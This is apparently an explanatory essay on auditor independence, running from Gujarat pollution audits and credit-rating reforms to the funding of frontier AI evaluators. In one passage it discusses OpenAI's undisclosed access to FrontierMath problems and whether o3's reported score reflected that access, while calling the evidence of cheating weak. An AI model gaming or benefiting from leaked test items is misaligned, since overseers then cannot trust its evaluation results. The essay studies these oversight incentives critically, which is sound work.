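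Pay for accuracy has the clearest evidence from timing. When it began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Nobody randomized the date, so something else could have changed at the same time. Pay for accuracy cannot explain the whole effect, because auditors under the new system had reported higher pollution from the start of the first year. Back-checks may also have mattered by themselves, since auditors who had recently had one became more accurate at their old-system plants as well. The larger fee probably mattered least, because doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it and the fee rose by only 21,000.

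India has since adopted one of the four changes nationally. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, which require random assignment of auditors to projects. The rules leave the fee and payment method to later guidelines, and they tell an agency to monitor auditors but do not require it to use back-checks. By Duflo and colleagues' argument, random assignment will achieve little if the guidelines set the fee below the cost of the work. The rules have no comparison group, so they will not provide a second test of the experiment's findings. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

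### A number that a second team can check

The back-check raises the chance that a false report is discovered, and in the economic models a rating agency's honesty depended on that chance. To deter a false report, the business at stake must be worth at least 50 times the gain from lying if the chance of discovery is 2 percent, but only five times the gain if it is 20 percent. In Gujarat the check also came within days.

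Comparing the two teams' readings worked because pollution is a physical quantity and both teams used the same standard procedures. One mismatch proves little, since emissions vary from day to day, so the scoring formula averaged the gaps over nine air and water measures. Suppose the gaps for an honest auditor scatter around zero with a standard deviation of one unit, and a dishonest auditor reads 0.3 units too low on average, roughly the bias under the old system. If the errors are independent, it takes about 45 paired readings to distinguish the bias from chance, or six or seven plants at seven pollutants per plant.

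Some AI evaluations produce a number of this sort. If an evaluator reports how many of 200 hacking tasks a model completed, a second team can run the same tasks on the same version, enough times to average out the model's randomness. Other verdicts are harder to check, either because they depend on judgment, such as whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, or because the evaluator never tested for a danger and there is no result to compare. A second team could still form its own view before seeing the first team's, which would at least reveal disagreements. It would not catch an error that both teams made, as S&P and Moody's did on the New Century deal.

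The old system in Gujarat also had some honest auditors. *What Does Reputation Buy?*, a companion paper by Duflo and colleagues, measures the accuracy of 17 firms that plants had chosen for themselves. Fifteen of them understated pollution on average, but their accuracy ranged from no detectable bias to 1.5 standard deviations too low. The more accurate firms seem to have earned more, and their clients suffered fewer costly penalties. Clients of a firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy had 22 percent fewer of these penalties than clients of a firm at the 25th.

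The economists' explanation is that cleaner plants hired strict auditors to show the board that they had little to hide. With 17 firms this is only suggestive, but it supports the old claim that reputation can keep auditors honest to some degree even when their clients pay them. This requires a regulator that can tell good auditors from bad, and the head of the board said that the board could. A strict AI evaluator could attract clients in the same way if regulators or large customers could tell it from a lax one.

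### Choosing and paying in the laboratory

Unlike the Gujarat experiment, laboratory experiments can change one feature of the market at a time. Experimenters pay volunteers to play auditors, managers and investors, and know the truth about every case.

Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, moved the power to hire and fire the auditor from managers to investors. Auditors then violated their independence significantly less often, and the market as a whole produced more value. Hurley, Mayhew and Obermire (2019), in *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, had an independent third party hire the auditors and told them that they worked on the investors' behalf. Audit quality rose even when the third party picked auditors at random, and rose further when it considered their past accuracy. The second rise resembles the jump in Gujarat when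 auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy.

Neither experiment separates choosing the auditor from paying the auditor. Pensamiento and Valdés separated the two in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, which studies audits of suppliers' working conditions and similar practices. Auditors saw noisy evidence about whether a firm was good or bad, then reported it as one or the other. In one version the firm both chose and paid the auditor, in another it only paid, and in a third it did neither.

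According to Pensamiento and Valdés's online appendix, auditors gave favorable reports 74 percent of the time when the firm had chosen and paid them, 60 percent when it had only paid them, and 64 percent when it had done neither. A second study found a smaller overall gap (69, 64 and 62 percent), which could have been due to chance. But when the evidence suggested that the firm was probably bad, auditors whom the firm had chosen and paid gave it a favorable report 42 percent of the time, against about 20 percent for the others. When the evidence was good, the groups hardly differed. An evaluator could therefore have a normal overall pass rate and still be lenient when the evidence is bad.

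Firms could see each auditor's record, and they rewarded leniency when they had the chance. In 65 percent of cases, the firm with first choice ended up with an auditor who had given favorable reports more than 80 percent of the time. The figure for stricter auditors was 34 to 42 percent.

Pensamiento and Valdés conclude that taking the choice of auditor away from the firm may be enough, even if the firm still pays. That would be convenient for AI policy, because developers have the money and governments could choose the auditors. But the experiment is too simple to settle the question. The fee was fixed at 60 tokens, and the firm could neither raise nor withhold it, whereas the Indian companies that bought consulting from their rating agencies could adjust what they spent. The experiment also had no version in which the firm chose the auditor without paying. The finding supports a fixed fee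 from the developer much better than a negotiated one.

### Bias that auditors do not notice

Auditors chosen by the firm in that experiment were no more likely to believe that it was good, but they reported in its favor anyway, apparently out of a sense of obligation. Older research suggests that a conflict of interest can also bias an auditor's judgment. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this moral seduction and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far such a conflict has compromised them.

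Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors' judgments depend on who hires them. They gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 percent of the time and the second group 21 percent. The difference is modest, but the only thing that varied between the groups was a line of text. The participants also had reason to be careful. The consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

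The next experiment put 112 members of the public into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each side, to negotiate the sale of a company. After advising their clients, the advisers privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value. They were told to be impartial and earned $3 extra if they came within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of experts had estimated. The estimates averaged $17.6 million among the sellers' advisers and $9.8 million among the buyers' advisers.

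How the advisers were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates. Some received a flat $9, some a share of the client's gain and some the prospect of future business, and even those on the flat fee leaned toward their clients. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a further experiment, in which every adviser received a flat fee, 57 percent of advisers bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25 percent of the estimates were.

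These advisers were advocates first, which an AI evaluator is not supposed to be. The reward for accuracy was small, and no participant risked a lawsuit. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may simply have wanted their private figures to match what they had just told their clients. The test on professional auditors more closely resembles AI evaluation, and its effect was smaller.

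Still, the results weaken the common defense that the developer's money had no influence, because an evaluator who says so may be sincere and wrong. The risk is greatest where the evidence is ambiguous, for example when a model fails a dangerous task and the evaluator must decide whether it lacks the ability or the test was badly set up. Codes of conduct, signed declarations and penalties for fraud all depend on people knowing their own motives, whereas a back-check measures the error whatever caused it.

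The Gujarat reforms may therefore work less well for evaluators of this kind than their headline result suggests. The audit firms in Gujarat reported readings bunched just under a legal limit but measured honestly elsewhere in the same season. This looks mostly like deliberate falsification, which responds to incentives. In the laboratory, a flat fee did not remove the advisers' bias. Random assignment might help more because it weakens the sense of having a client, but an evaluator who spends months working with a developer's engineers can acquire that sense without having been chosen by the developer.

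Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, reviewed audit systems in finance, health, the environment and other fields, and concluded from them that AI audits need independence in both the selection and the payment of auditors. A direct test on AI evaluators could be much cheaper than the Gujarat experiment. Researchers could give several teams the same model and the same ambiguous test results, tell some of them that the developer had picked them, and compare their reports. This would measure bias in judgment, but it would capture the pressure from possibly losing access to the next model only if the teams had real access to lose.

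## What changed when regulators reformed credit ratings after 2008

While the economists in Gujarat were assigning auditors to factories, the US Senate voted to have rating agencies assigned to mortgage securities in a similar way. A weaker version of the idea became part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 in response to the financial crisis. Other parts of the act took credit ratings out of federal rules and made the rating agencies easier to sue. The European Union wrote its own laws at about the same time.

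These reforms are a cruder test than the Gujarat experiment because they applied to every agency at once and came after the market for mortgage securities had collapsed. But they show what agencies, issuers and regulators did when real rules changed, with far more money at stake than in a laboratory.

### The assignment board

Senator Al Franken of Minnesota proposed that a board overseen by the SEC should choose which agency gives each structured security its first rating. Issuers would still have paid for the ratings, but they could not have threatened to take their next deal to a more generous agency. The proposal resembles the laboratory experiment in which firms paid auditors they had not chosen, which made the auditors stricter.

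The final law, section 939F, gave the SEC more discretion. It required the SEC to study the idea and then, by rule, to stop issuers from choosing their rating agency, as the SEC judged "necessary or appropriate". According to *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a summary by the law firm Chapman, the SEC could also decline to do this if it decided another system would serve investors better.

In December 2012 the SEC's staff reported on three options: a system for assigning agencies to deals, changes to an existing rule on sharing deal data, and new ways of paying agencies that would reward accuracy. According to the law firm Orrick, the report recommended only a roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013. An advisory committee reconsidered the assignment system in 2019 and 2020 and declined to recommend it. According to the Structured Finance Association (2021), a trade group, the committee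 instead proposed that issuers disclose how they chose their agency, that agencies disclose more about their criteria, and that bondholders periodically ratify the choice of agency. The association supported the disclosure by issuers but called ratification by bondholders unworkable for structured products. The SEC has never created the board that would assign agencies.

The industry's objections explain part of this. One financial trade group told the SEC that the system would be "costly, imperfect, and untested" and that every way of paying agencies involves unavoidable conflicts. In 2011 nobody could have refuted the charge that it was untested. The Gujarat results came out two years later, but they only partly answer that objection, because a back-check there took days and a mortgage bond may take years to default. A board would have had to assign work for a long time before it knew which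 agencies deserved it, and a plain lottery would have guaranteed business to even the worst of them.

The wording of the law probably mattered as much. Congress told the SEC to act but let it decide whether action was needed, so the agency could comply by continuing to study the question.

### Deal data for uninvited agencies

The SEC had already tried a milder remedy in December 2009, when it amended Rule 17g-5 so that agencies could see the data behind a structured security even if the issuer had not hired them. According to the SEC, a hired agency keeps a password-protected list of the deals it is rating, with links to websites where the arranger must post everything it gives the agency, at the same time. The SEC hoped that other agencies would publish competing ratings, which would expose lenient ones and help the hired agency's analysts resist pressure.

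In 2025, three trade groups for property lenders, mortgage bankers and securities firms asked the SEC to drop the posting requirement. The *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Rule 17g-5 under the Exchange Act*, from CREFC, MBA and SIFMA, says they know of no unsolicited rating since the rule took effect in 2010. Their members bear the cost of posting, so the groups have reason to call it useless. But an older GlobalCapital column, *Dealers should pay for credit ratings*, had reached much the same view, calling the rule a "damp squib".

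Agencies did occasionally publish comments on deals they had not rated. Asset Securitization Report's *Open Conflict* mentions a few, including one by Moody's on a $289.5 million mortgage deal in 2011. Some of the agencies that issuers did hire also liked the rule. In Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics*, a Fitch executive was glad that all agencies now received the same information.

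Uninvited agencies have little reason to issue ratings, because they have to do the whole analysis for no fee and may annoy an issuer that could hire them next time. The SEC also requires an agency that looks at the data on ten or more securities in a year to promise to rate at least a tenth of them, so opening 50 files would commit it to five unpaid ratings. Arrangers must also post the substance of their conversations with the agencies they hire, and according to the petition they often write letters instead of talking.

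The rule gave outsiders access but no reason to use it. A law that let any qualified AI evaluator test what the developer's chosen evaluator tests could fail in the same way. However, grant-funded evaluators have more reason to do unpaid work than commercial rating agencies had.

### Liability for bad ratings

Before the Dodd-Frank Act, investors who sued the agencies rarely got as far as a trial. The act lowered the standard, so an investor had to show only that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. It also made it easier for the SEC to bring claims.

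Section 939G went further by making an agency liable as an expert, much like an accountant, for a rating that appeared with its consent in a bond's registration documents. The agencies refused their consent. Public offerings of asset-backed securities had to include ratings, so that market froze, and the SEC suspended the section for structured products. The section remained in force for corporate bonds, but it had little effect there because issuers left the ratings out. When a government requires outside certification, the certifiers can stop the market by withholding it, and they can use that power to refuse liability. There are only a handful of capable AI evaluators, so a similar refusal by them would be at least as effective.

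The other liability provisions took effect immediately, and *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) tested how these provisions affected corporate ratings. If the threat of lawsuits made agencies more careful, ratings should have become more accurate. But nobody sues an agency for giving a junk rating to a company that survives, so an agency could reduce its risk of being sued by lowering its ratings, whatever its analysts believed. Investors who understood this would pay less attention to downgrades.

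The study compared ratings from 2006 until July 2010 with ratings from then until May 2012. The table also shows the industries where Fitch had its smallest market share. Moody's and S&P earned the most from their reputations in those industries, so they had the strongest reason to protect them there.

| Change after Dodd-Frank | All industries | Industries where Fitch was weakest |
|---|---|---|
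| Odds of a junk rating | 1.19 times higher | 2.27 times higher |
| Odds of a "false warning" | 1.84 times higher | 8.21 times higher |
| Fall in bond price after a downgrade | smaller by 0.37 points (from 1.02% to 0.65%) | smaller by 1.08 points |
| Fall in share price after a downgrade | smaller by 1.21 points (from 2.46% to 1.25%) | smaller by 2.98 points |

The change in the first row is modest. If 30 percent of bonds had been rated junk before, odds 1.19 times higher would raise that to about 34 percent.

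The large change in the second row is weak evidence. A "false warning" here is a junk rating on a bond that does not default within a year, and most junk bonds do not default that soon. By Fitch's ten-year figures, about 99 in 100 companies rated BB+ would avoid default in any given year. The count of false warnings also rises whenever the economy recovers and defaults fall, as they did after 2009. It helps that Dimitrov and colleagues controlled for market conditions, found no similar shift around the 2001 recession where Fitch was weak, and found that ratings became more conservative as the law's passage became more certain.

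The smaller price reactions are more persuasive because they suggest that investors learned less from downgrades. Investors reacted to upgrades as before. The result covers only corporate bonds, which had not been the problem, and Dimitrov and colleagues warn that it may not apply to structured products.

The agencies' caution seems to have hurt low-rated companies. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that these companies cut borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies. An AI evaluator liable only for dangers it failed to report could likewise protect itself by warning about every model. Some bias toward caution may be worth having where a missed danger could be catastrophic, but if every model carried a warning, readers could not tell which warnings mattered or use them to make decisions.

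### Europe's rules on the relationship

European lawmakers focused on the relationship between agency and issuer. In 2011 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) began supervising the agencies directly and gained the power to fine them. A 2013 regulation limited how far an agency's shareholders could own or control the companies it rated. It also required two agencies to rate each structured security and, for repackaged securities only, made issuers change agencies after at most four years.

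Bush considers this a better approach than the American one and would extend rotation to all structured products. But there is little evidence for rotation. Issuers have sold few repackaged securities since the crisis, so the rule has rarely applied, and Gujarat's old rotation rule offered little protection.

The double-rating rule should do more to limit rating shopping. In the earlier example of three honest raters, an issuer that publishes only the best rating gains two-thirds of a notch on average. If it has to publish two, the average gain falls to a third of a notch. The rule doesn't help when both agencies make the same mistake or both soften their grades.

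The Conversation reported in 2019 that ESMA had fined Fitch's French, Spanish and British companies a total of €5.13 million over their ratings of Renault, the retailer Casino and a third organization. A shareholder with an indirect 20 percent stake in each Fitch company sat on the boards of all three rated organizations. This is the conflict that Kedia and colleagues measured at Moody's, but a supervisor with access to the share register could find it without statistics. In 2018 China suspended the licenses of Dagong, one of its largest agencies, for giving regulators false information and charging borrowers very high fees.

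### Structured ratings after the crisis

Two studies suggest that agencies rated structured products more honestly after 2008. *The impact of regulatory changes on rating behaviour* tests for shopping using the number of ratings a security has, and for catering using how closely the agencies agree. An agency that inflates its grade to keep a client has reason to stop once it matches its rival, so unusually close agreement can be a sign of catering. On this measure, catering seems to have disappeared after the new rules. Chu and Rysman (2019), in *Competition and Strategic Incentives in the Market for Credit Ratings*, adapted a model from auction theory to estimate how much agencies inflated grades, and found that they did so less after the crisis.

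Neither result shows that the rules were responsible. Investors had just lost a great deal of money by trusting ratings, and there were few deals left to compete for. Bolton and colleagues' model predicts less ratings inflation in those conditions even without new rules.

Flynn and Ghent's *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* is less reassuring. New agencies entered the structured finance market in these years and gave higher ratings than the established ones, especially on interest-only tranches. As the newcomers gained share in a type of product, the established agencies' ratings became more generous too. The incentive to inflate ratings should have been weak at the time, because reputations were at their lowest and fees were scarce. The results are disappointing for the American and European lawmakers who had hoped that more agencies would mean better ratings.

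Rating agencies kept competing as the market recovered. S&P returned to rating a large class of commercial mortgage bonds in 2016 after a year-long ban. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies approach a crossroad in CMBS* reported that investors feared an "arms race" in which agencies would let issuers lend more against the same property.

Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), founded in 2010 as an alternative to the big three, ranked first in mortgage securities in 2025, according to Bancroft's *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS* (2026). Fitch finished narrowly ahead of S&P in other asset-backed securities. But the big three's share of ratings across all bonds has hardly changed. They issued 95.1 percent of outstanding ratings worldwide in 2019, according to SEC figures that Bush cites. The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings, which Dodd-Frank created, still monitors the industry. Its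 most recent staff report is from April 2026, according to the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* page.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

Section 939A targeted the regulatory license by requiring every federal agency to find where its regulations relied on credit ratings and substitute another standard, as the Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings* explains. *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* supports the premise that this reliance inflated ratings. It found that after the SEC wrote ratings into its rules in 1975, companies were more likely to default than earlier companies with the same grade.

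The change reduced one kind of ratings shopping. When S&P and Moody's put a company on opposite sides of the line between investment grade and junk, a third rating, usually from Fitch, could decide which side it fell on, because many rules counted the lower of two ratings but the middle of three. *The Game Changer* (2021) found that after Dodd-Frank, companies near the line were less likely to buy a third rating, and that it affected their borrowing costs much less when they did.

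However, Congress had removed ratings only from federal rules. US states regulate insurance, and they still use ratings to set how much capital an insurer must hold against a bond or loan. An unrated loan counts as the riskiest kind. The insurer can ask the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body, to assess the loan, or get a rating from an agency. The NAIC treats AAA ratings from all recognized agencies as equal.

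Insurers have since moved heavily into private credit, loans that funds and other investors make directly to companies. These loans usually have no public rating, so agencies grade them in private rating letters that only the borrower and selected investors see. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) reports that such letters made up 25 percent of the securities filings the NAIC reviewed in 2023 and 42 percent in 2024. Smaller agencies, including Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, issue more than 80 percent of the private ratings that insurers use.

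### The dispute over private ratings

The NAIC compared some of these letters with its own judgments, according to *Financial Times* coverage in an annex that the agency Scope Ratings (2026) sent to ESMA. Private ratings in 2023 averaged 2.74 notches above the NAIC's assessments, with a gap of 3 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. Of 109 securities that moved from an NAIC assessment to a private rating that year, 80 percent received a higher rating and 4 percent a lower one. Eight rose by six notches or more, all of them rated by small agencies.

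Fitch used the study to criticize its smaller rivals. KBRA called the study "statistically unsound", and in May 2025 the NAIC withdrew it for further editing.

The figures are weaker evidence against the agencies than they look. An insurer has little reason to buy a second opinion unless it expects a better one, so most second opinions would be upgrades even if every agency were honest. If private loans are as hard to grade as the complex products in the earlier calculation, shopping among five honest raters could add about 2.3 notches, which is most of the gap. The insurer would hold just as little capital whether the higher grades came from shopping or from dishonest ratings. One research firm estimated that US life insurers would need another $30 billion to $35 billion in capital if the NAIC's grades replaced the private ones.

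Egan-Jones, the agency whose investor-paid ratings economists had compared with S&P's, has drawn the most criticism. It issued more than 3,600 ratings in 2024 with about 20 analysts, or about 180 each. The firm says its analysts have on average more than 13 days for a new deal and that updates take less time. If those were full working days spent on one deal at a time, 20 analysts could finish fewer than 400 new deals a year, so the other ratings would have to be updates or overlapping work. The firm reports far fewer defaults than its private ratings imply. In January 2026 Bermuda, where many insurers hold reserves, removed it from the list of recognized agencies. In March the SEC, reviewing its application to rate two more kinds of debt, questioned whether it could "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity".

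Insurers benefit from inflated ratings when their capital rules reward a higher grade, so Egan-Jones's main defense, that investors have no reason to want them, fails in their case. Because the rating letter is secret, neither other investors nor rival agencies can challenge it. An AI evaluation would be open to the same abuse if only the developer and a few customers could read it and it gave them some legal advantage, whichever of them paid.

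KBRA has defended its private ratings by saying that it uses the same staff and methods for them as for public ratings. It also says its private structured finance ratings have been more stable, scoring 97.7 percent on its stability measure against 96 percent for public ones. Stability is weak evidence of accuracy, since an agency that never reviewed a loan after rating it would score perfectly. KBRA also gave a top rating to securities from Tricolor, a subprime car lender, a few months before Tricolor went bankrupt amid fraud allegations in 2025.

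Defaults may eventually settle part of the argument. Fitch counted 28 defaulting borrowers among 302 companies with private credit debt in 2025, a record 9.2 percent, according to The Star's *US private credit defaults hit record 9.2%* (2026). That total includes negotiated restructurings and doesn't show which agency rated each loan, so it can't be used to distinguish lenient agencies from strict ones. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reports newer research that found that ratings systematically understate risk.

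Regulators have moved cautiously on private ratings. The EU's rating law excludes them, and ESMA asked in spring 2026 for evidence on whether that should change. KBRA's chief rating officer said he would welcome full regulation. In Britain, insurers may use private ratings to inform their own ratings but not to replace them. In October 2026, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said that private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system for now, but that regulators needed more information (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*).

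### Why issuers still pay

Issuers kept paying for public ratings throughout the reforms. The best argument for this arrangement is still that everyone can read the ratings. The conflict of interest is also easy to understand. GlobalCapital argues that an issuer always wants a higher rating, whereas investors may want a higher or lower one depending on what they hold. The dispute over insurers' private letter ratings supports that argument.

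The agencies also had large profits to protect. Moody's profit margin reached 49 percent in 2017, according to Bush. Issuers liked choosing their rating agency. Of the groups with much influence over the SEC, only the smaller agencies stood to gain from an assignment board, which would have sent them work.

The Conversation published an argument for keeping the issuer-pays model and prosecuting individual analysts who break the conflict rules. Prosecution might deter an analyst who knowingly gives a favorable rating in return for a fee, but it would do little about bias like that in Moore and colleagues' experiments, where advisers favored their clients without noticing.

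GlobalCapital proposed instead that the banks that arrange and trade bonds should jointly own and fund an agency, as they already do with some clearing houses. These banks gain most from a market in which investors trust ratings, and their staff know how to get a weak deal past a rating model. In theory, they would also check one another's conduct. A single bank could no longer threaten to take its business elsewhere. But the pressure documented in S&P's and Moody's files came largely from arranging banks, and all of them earn more when deals are easier to sell. Joint ownership might end favors for the biggest clients but lower the standard for everyone.

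## Who funds AI evaluators and what rules they set themselves

Frontier developers run most of the tests in their system cards themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and links each to the organisation that carried it out and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal, an average of nearly five per card. Outsiders carried out the other 166 or so, about two per card. Only the outside evaluations are comparable to credit ratings, since the internal ones are more like a company's unaudited accounts.

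The same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and in some cases a developer funds an evaluator that helps assess its models. The evaluators' money comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would produce. Some funders would recur even by chance. If 20 funders made 40 grants at random, they would average two each, but the busiest would typically make about five. Concentration beyond that level matters because an evaluator that falls out with one funder has few others to ask.

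The mapping depends on what evaluators and funders disclose, so money that passes through an intermediary may be hard to trace. It also includes only evaluations reported in system cards, so it misses any that a developer commissioned and left out, and cannot detect rating shopping. The count gives a two-day test the same weight as one that took months.

### Fees from developers

METR, the nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do and whether developers could lose control of them, takes no fees from developers and reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its money comes from foundations, wealthy individuals, pooled charitable funds and Britain's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office.

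Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems and also evaluates models, allows itself to charge developers for evaluations. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* requires it to say publicly when a developer has paid for one. The developer must say so too, including when it uses the result to satisfy a regulator. As of November 3, 2026, Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations.

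Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), sells its services. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic since 2024, but leaves out some engagements worth less than $30,000. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and spends the profits mainly on its public research. It prefers projects in which it keeps full editorial independence over anything it can publish. The developers it works for therefore help pay for the research that outsiders rely on to judge them, although donors provide most of its income.

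An earlier case shows how an honest paid audit can still give the public little information. Pymetrics, which screened job applicants with short computer games, paid computer scientists at Northeastern University, led by Christo Wilson, to audit its software. They examined the source code to see whether the company actually checked its models against the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. They concluded that it did and published the results in 2021 in a paper co-written with Pymetrics staff.

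The audit could help Pymetrics even if its findings were accurate, because it did not test whether people who did well at the games would do well at the job. Picking applicants at random would also tend to pass the four-fifths rule. A developer that negotiates what its evaluator tests can get a similar benefit, for example by having it check whether a model refuses harmful requests in English but not in other languages.

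In the other case, OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024 and kept mostly private so that models could not learn the answers. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, compared with about 2 percent for the best earlier models. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI had agreed not to reveal the funding or the access before the o3 announcement, and the arrangement became widely known only in January 2025, when it emerged that some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that it was holding back a separate set to check.

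In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, which solved about 10 percent of the problems. This is weak evidence of cheating, because the public version differed from the one OpenAI had tested and used less computing power, and Epoch AI had changed the problem set. The harm was to readers in December, who did not know about OpenAI's access and so could not take it into account. Epoch AI now discloses its relationship with OpenAI, which has continued. In 2026 it worked for OpenAI on an audit of FrontierMath's data and on a tool for checking solutions to open problems. That year it also evaluated a Google DeepMind mathematics system on FrontierMath, which OpenAI, a competitor, had paid for.

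Researchers would have to compare paid and unpaid evaluators to find out whether fees change verdicts, as economists have done with bond ratings. The ICML mapping has too few evaluations to show a moderate effect. Suppose half of its 166 outside evaluations were paid, and that the unpaid evaluators reported a serious problem 30 percent of the time and the paid ones 20 percent. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if payment made no difference. A reliable test would need nearly 300 evaluations in each group. Both groups would also have to cover similar models and risks, because a developer may hire evaluators for the subjects on which it expects to do well.

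### Gifts from developers' staff

Transluce received no money directly from AI developers in 2025, but 6 percent of its revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 percent from those of Anthropic employees. All of it was unrestricted. METR, according to its *Why donate?*, cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

Employees who donate their own money to Transluce have less control over it than a client would, because they have no contract with it and cannot limit what it publishes. They may also be giving because they want someone to keep an eye on their employer. But Transluce would notice if they stopped. If its revenue were $10 million, Anthropic's staff would have given $3.2 million, more than Transluce would lose by forgoing several half-million-dollar fees. The donors may also hold much of their wealth in shares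 of the company that Transluce might criticise. The policy gives the percentages but not the number of donors, which matters because two large donors could put pressure on Transluce far more easily than two hundred small ones.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the effective altruism movement's forum, compares safety organisations that depend on wealth from Anthropic to a research institute funded by the drug company whose drugs it tests. The institute becomes less able to say that a drug doesn't work, even if everyone is honest and the drugs are good. The comparison is too harsh for Transluce, since employees giving privately are not the company, but the point about becoming less able to report bad results does not depend on anyone's motives.

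Both evaluators' rules apply to people who work for a developer. Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked there when they gave, so its published percentages exclude someone who left a week earlier with a large shareholding. Asking donors about their shareholdings would close this gap.

Avoiding developers' money does not fully protect an evaluator's reputation. In September 2026, critics attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. An evaluator that depends on grants from a few like-minded foundations will look partisan to people who distrust those foundations.

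### Free computing credits

Testing a model thoroughly means running it many thousands of times. Developers charge for this by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word, but often give evaluators tokens for free. METR makes "significant" use of free tokens. METR took no payment for its 2026 assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

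Free tokens for testing the donor's own model are the easiest to defend. If METR had to buy them, it would be giving charitable donations to the company it was assessing. But METR also uses free tokens for its research and engineering, which saves it money it would otherwise have to raise. The sums can be large for a small organisation. OpenAI gave MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, access to ChatGPT Pro and Codex, which MATS's *Financial Transparency* valued at $120,000 in March 2026. Transluce may accept such credits but must disclose them in any research that used them.

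*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between deciding what to test and controlling the resources needed to test it. It classifies a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but a developer's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. In the 12 African evaluation projects studied, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the resources never achieved more than partial independence. Twelve projects, classified from published documents, can only illustrate the point. The classification also overstates the independence that grants provide, because a foundation can still refuse to renew them.

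### Shares and other business

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio, and explains that any gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This reasoning makes sense for a research institute, which needs a larger budget if AI advances quickly, but such investments are more awkward for an evaluator, because a report that hurt the industry's share prices would also reduce the evaluator's reserves.

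AI developers can also own shares in evaluators. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that develops methods for examining the inner workings of AI models, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of the evaluators that would work inside it. A competitor's stake would push an evaluator to judge more harshly. That is less dangerous to the public than leniency, but it would give OpenAI an easy excuse to dismiss a bad result.

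Commercial firms raise a different problem, because evaluation may be a small part of what they sell. Anthropic also uses Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Claude models to Accenture's clients. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so it hardly depends on Anthropic. In the model of Mathis and colleagues, this favors honesty. But the Indian rating agencies also had many clients, and they still gave better ratings to the companies that bought other services from them.

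### AEF-1 and the forum's letter

The main rules evaluators have agreed among themselves are in AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum published on December 4, 2025. The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the other founding members as METR, RAND, SecureBio, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute.

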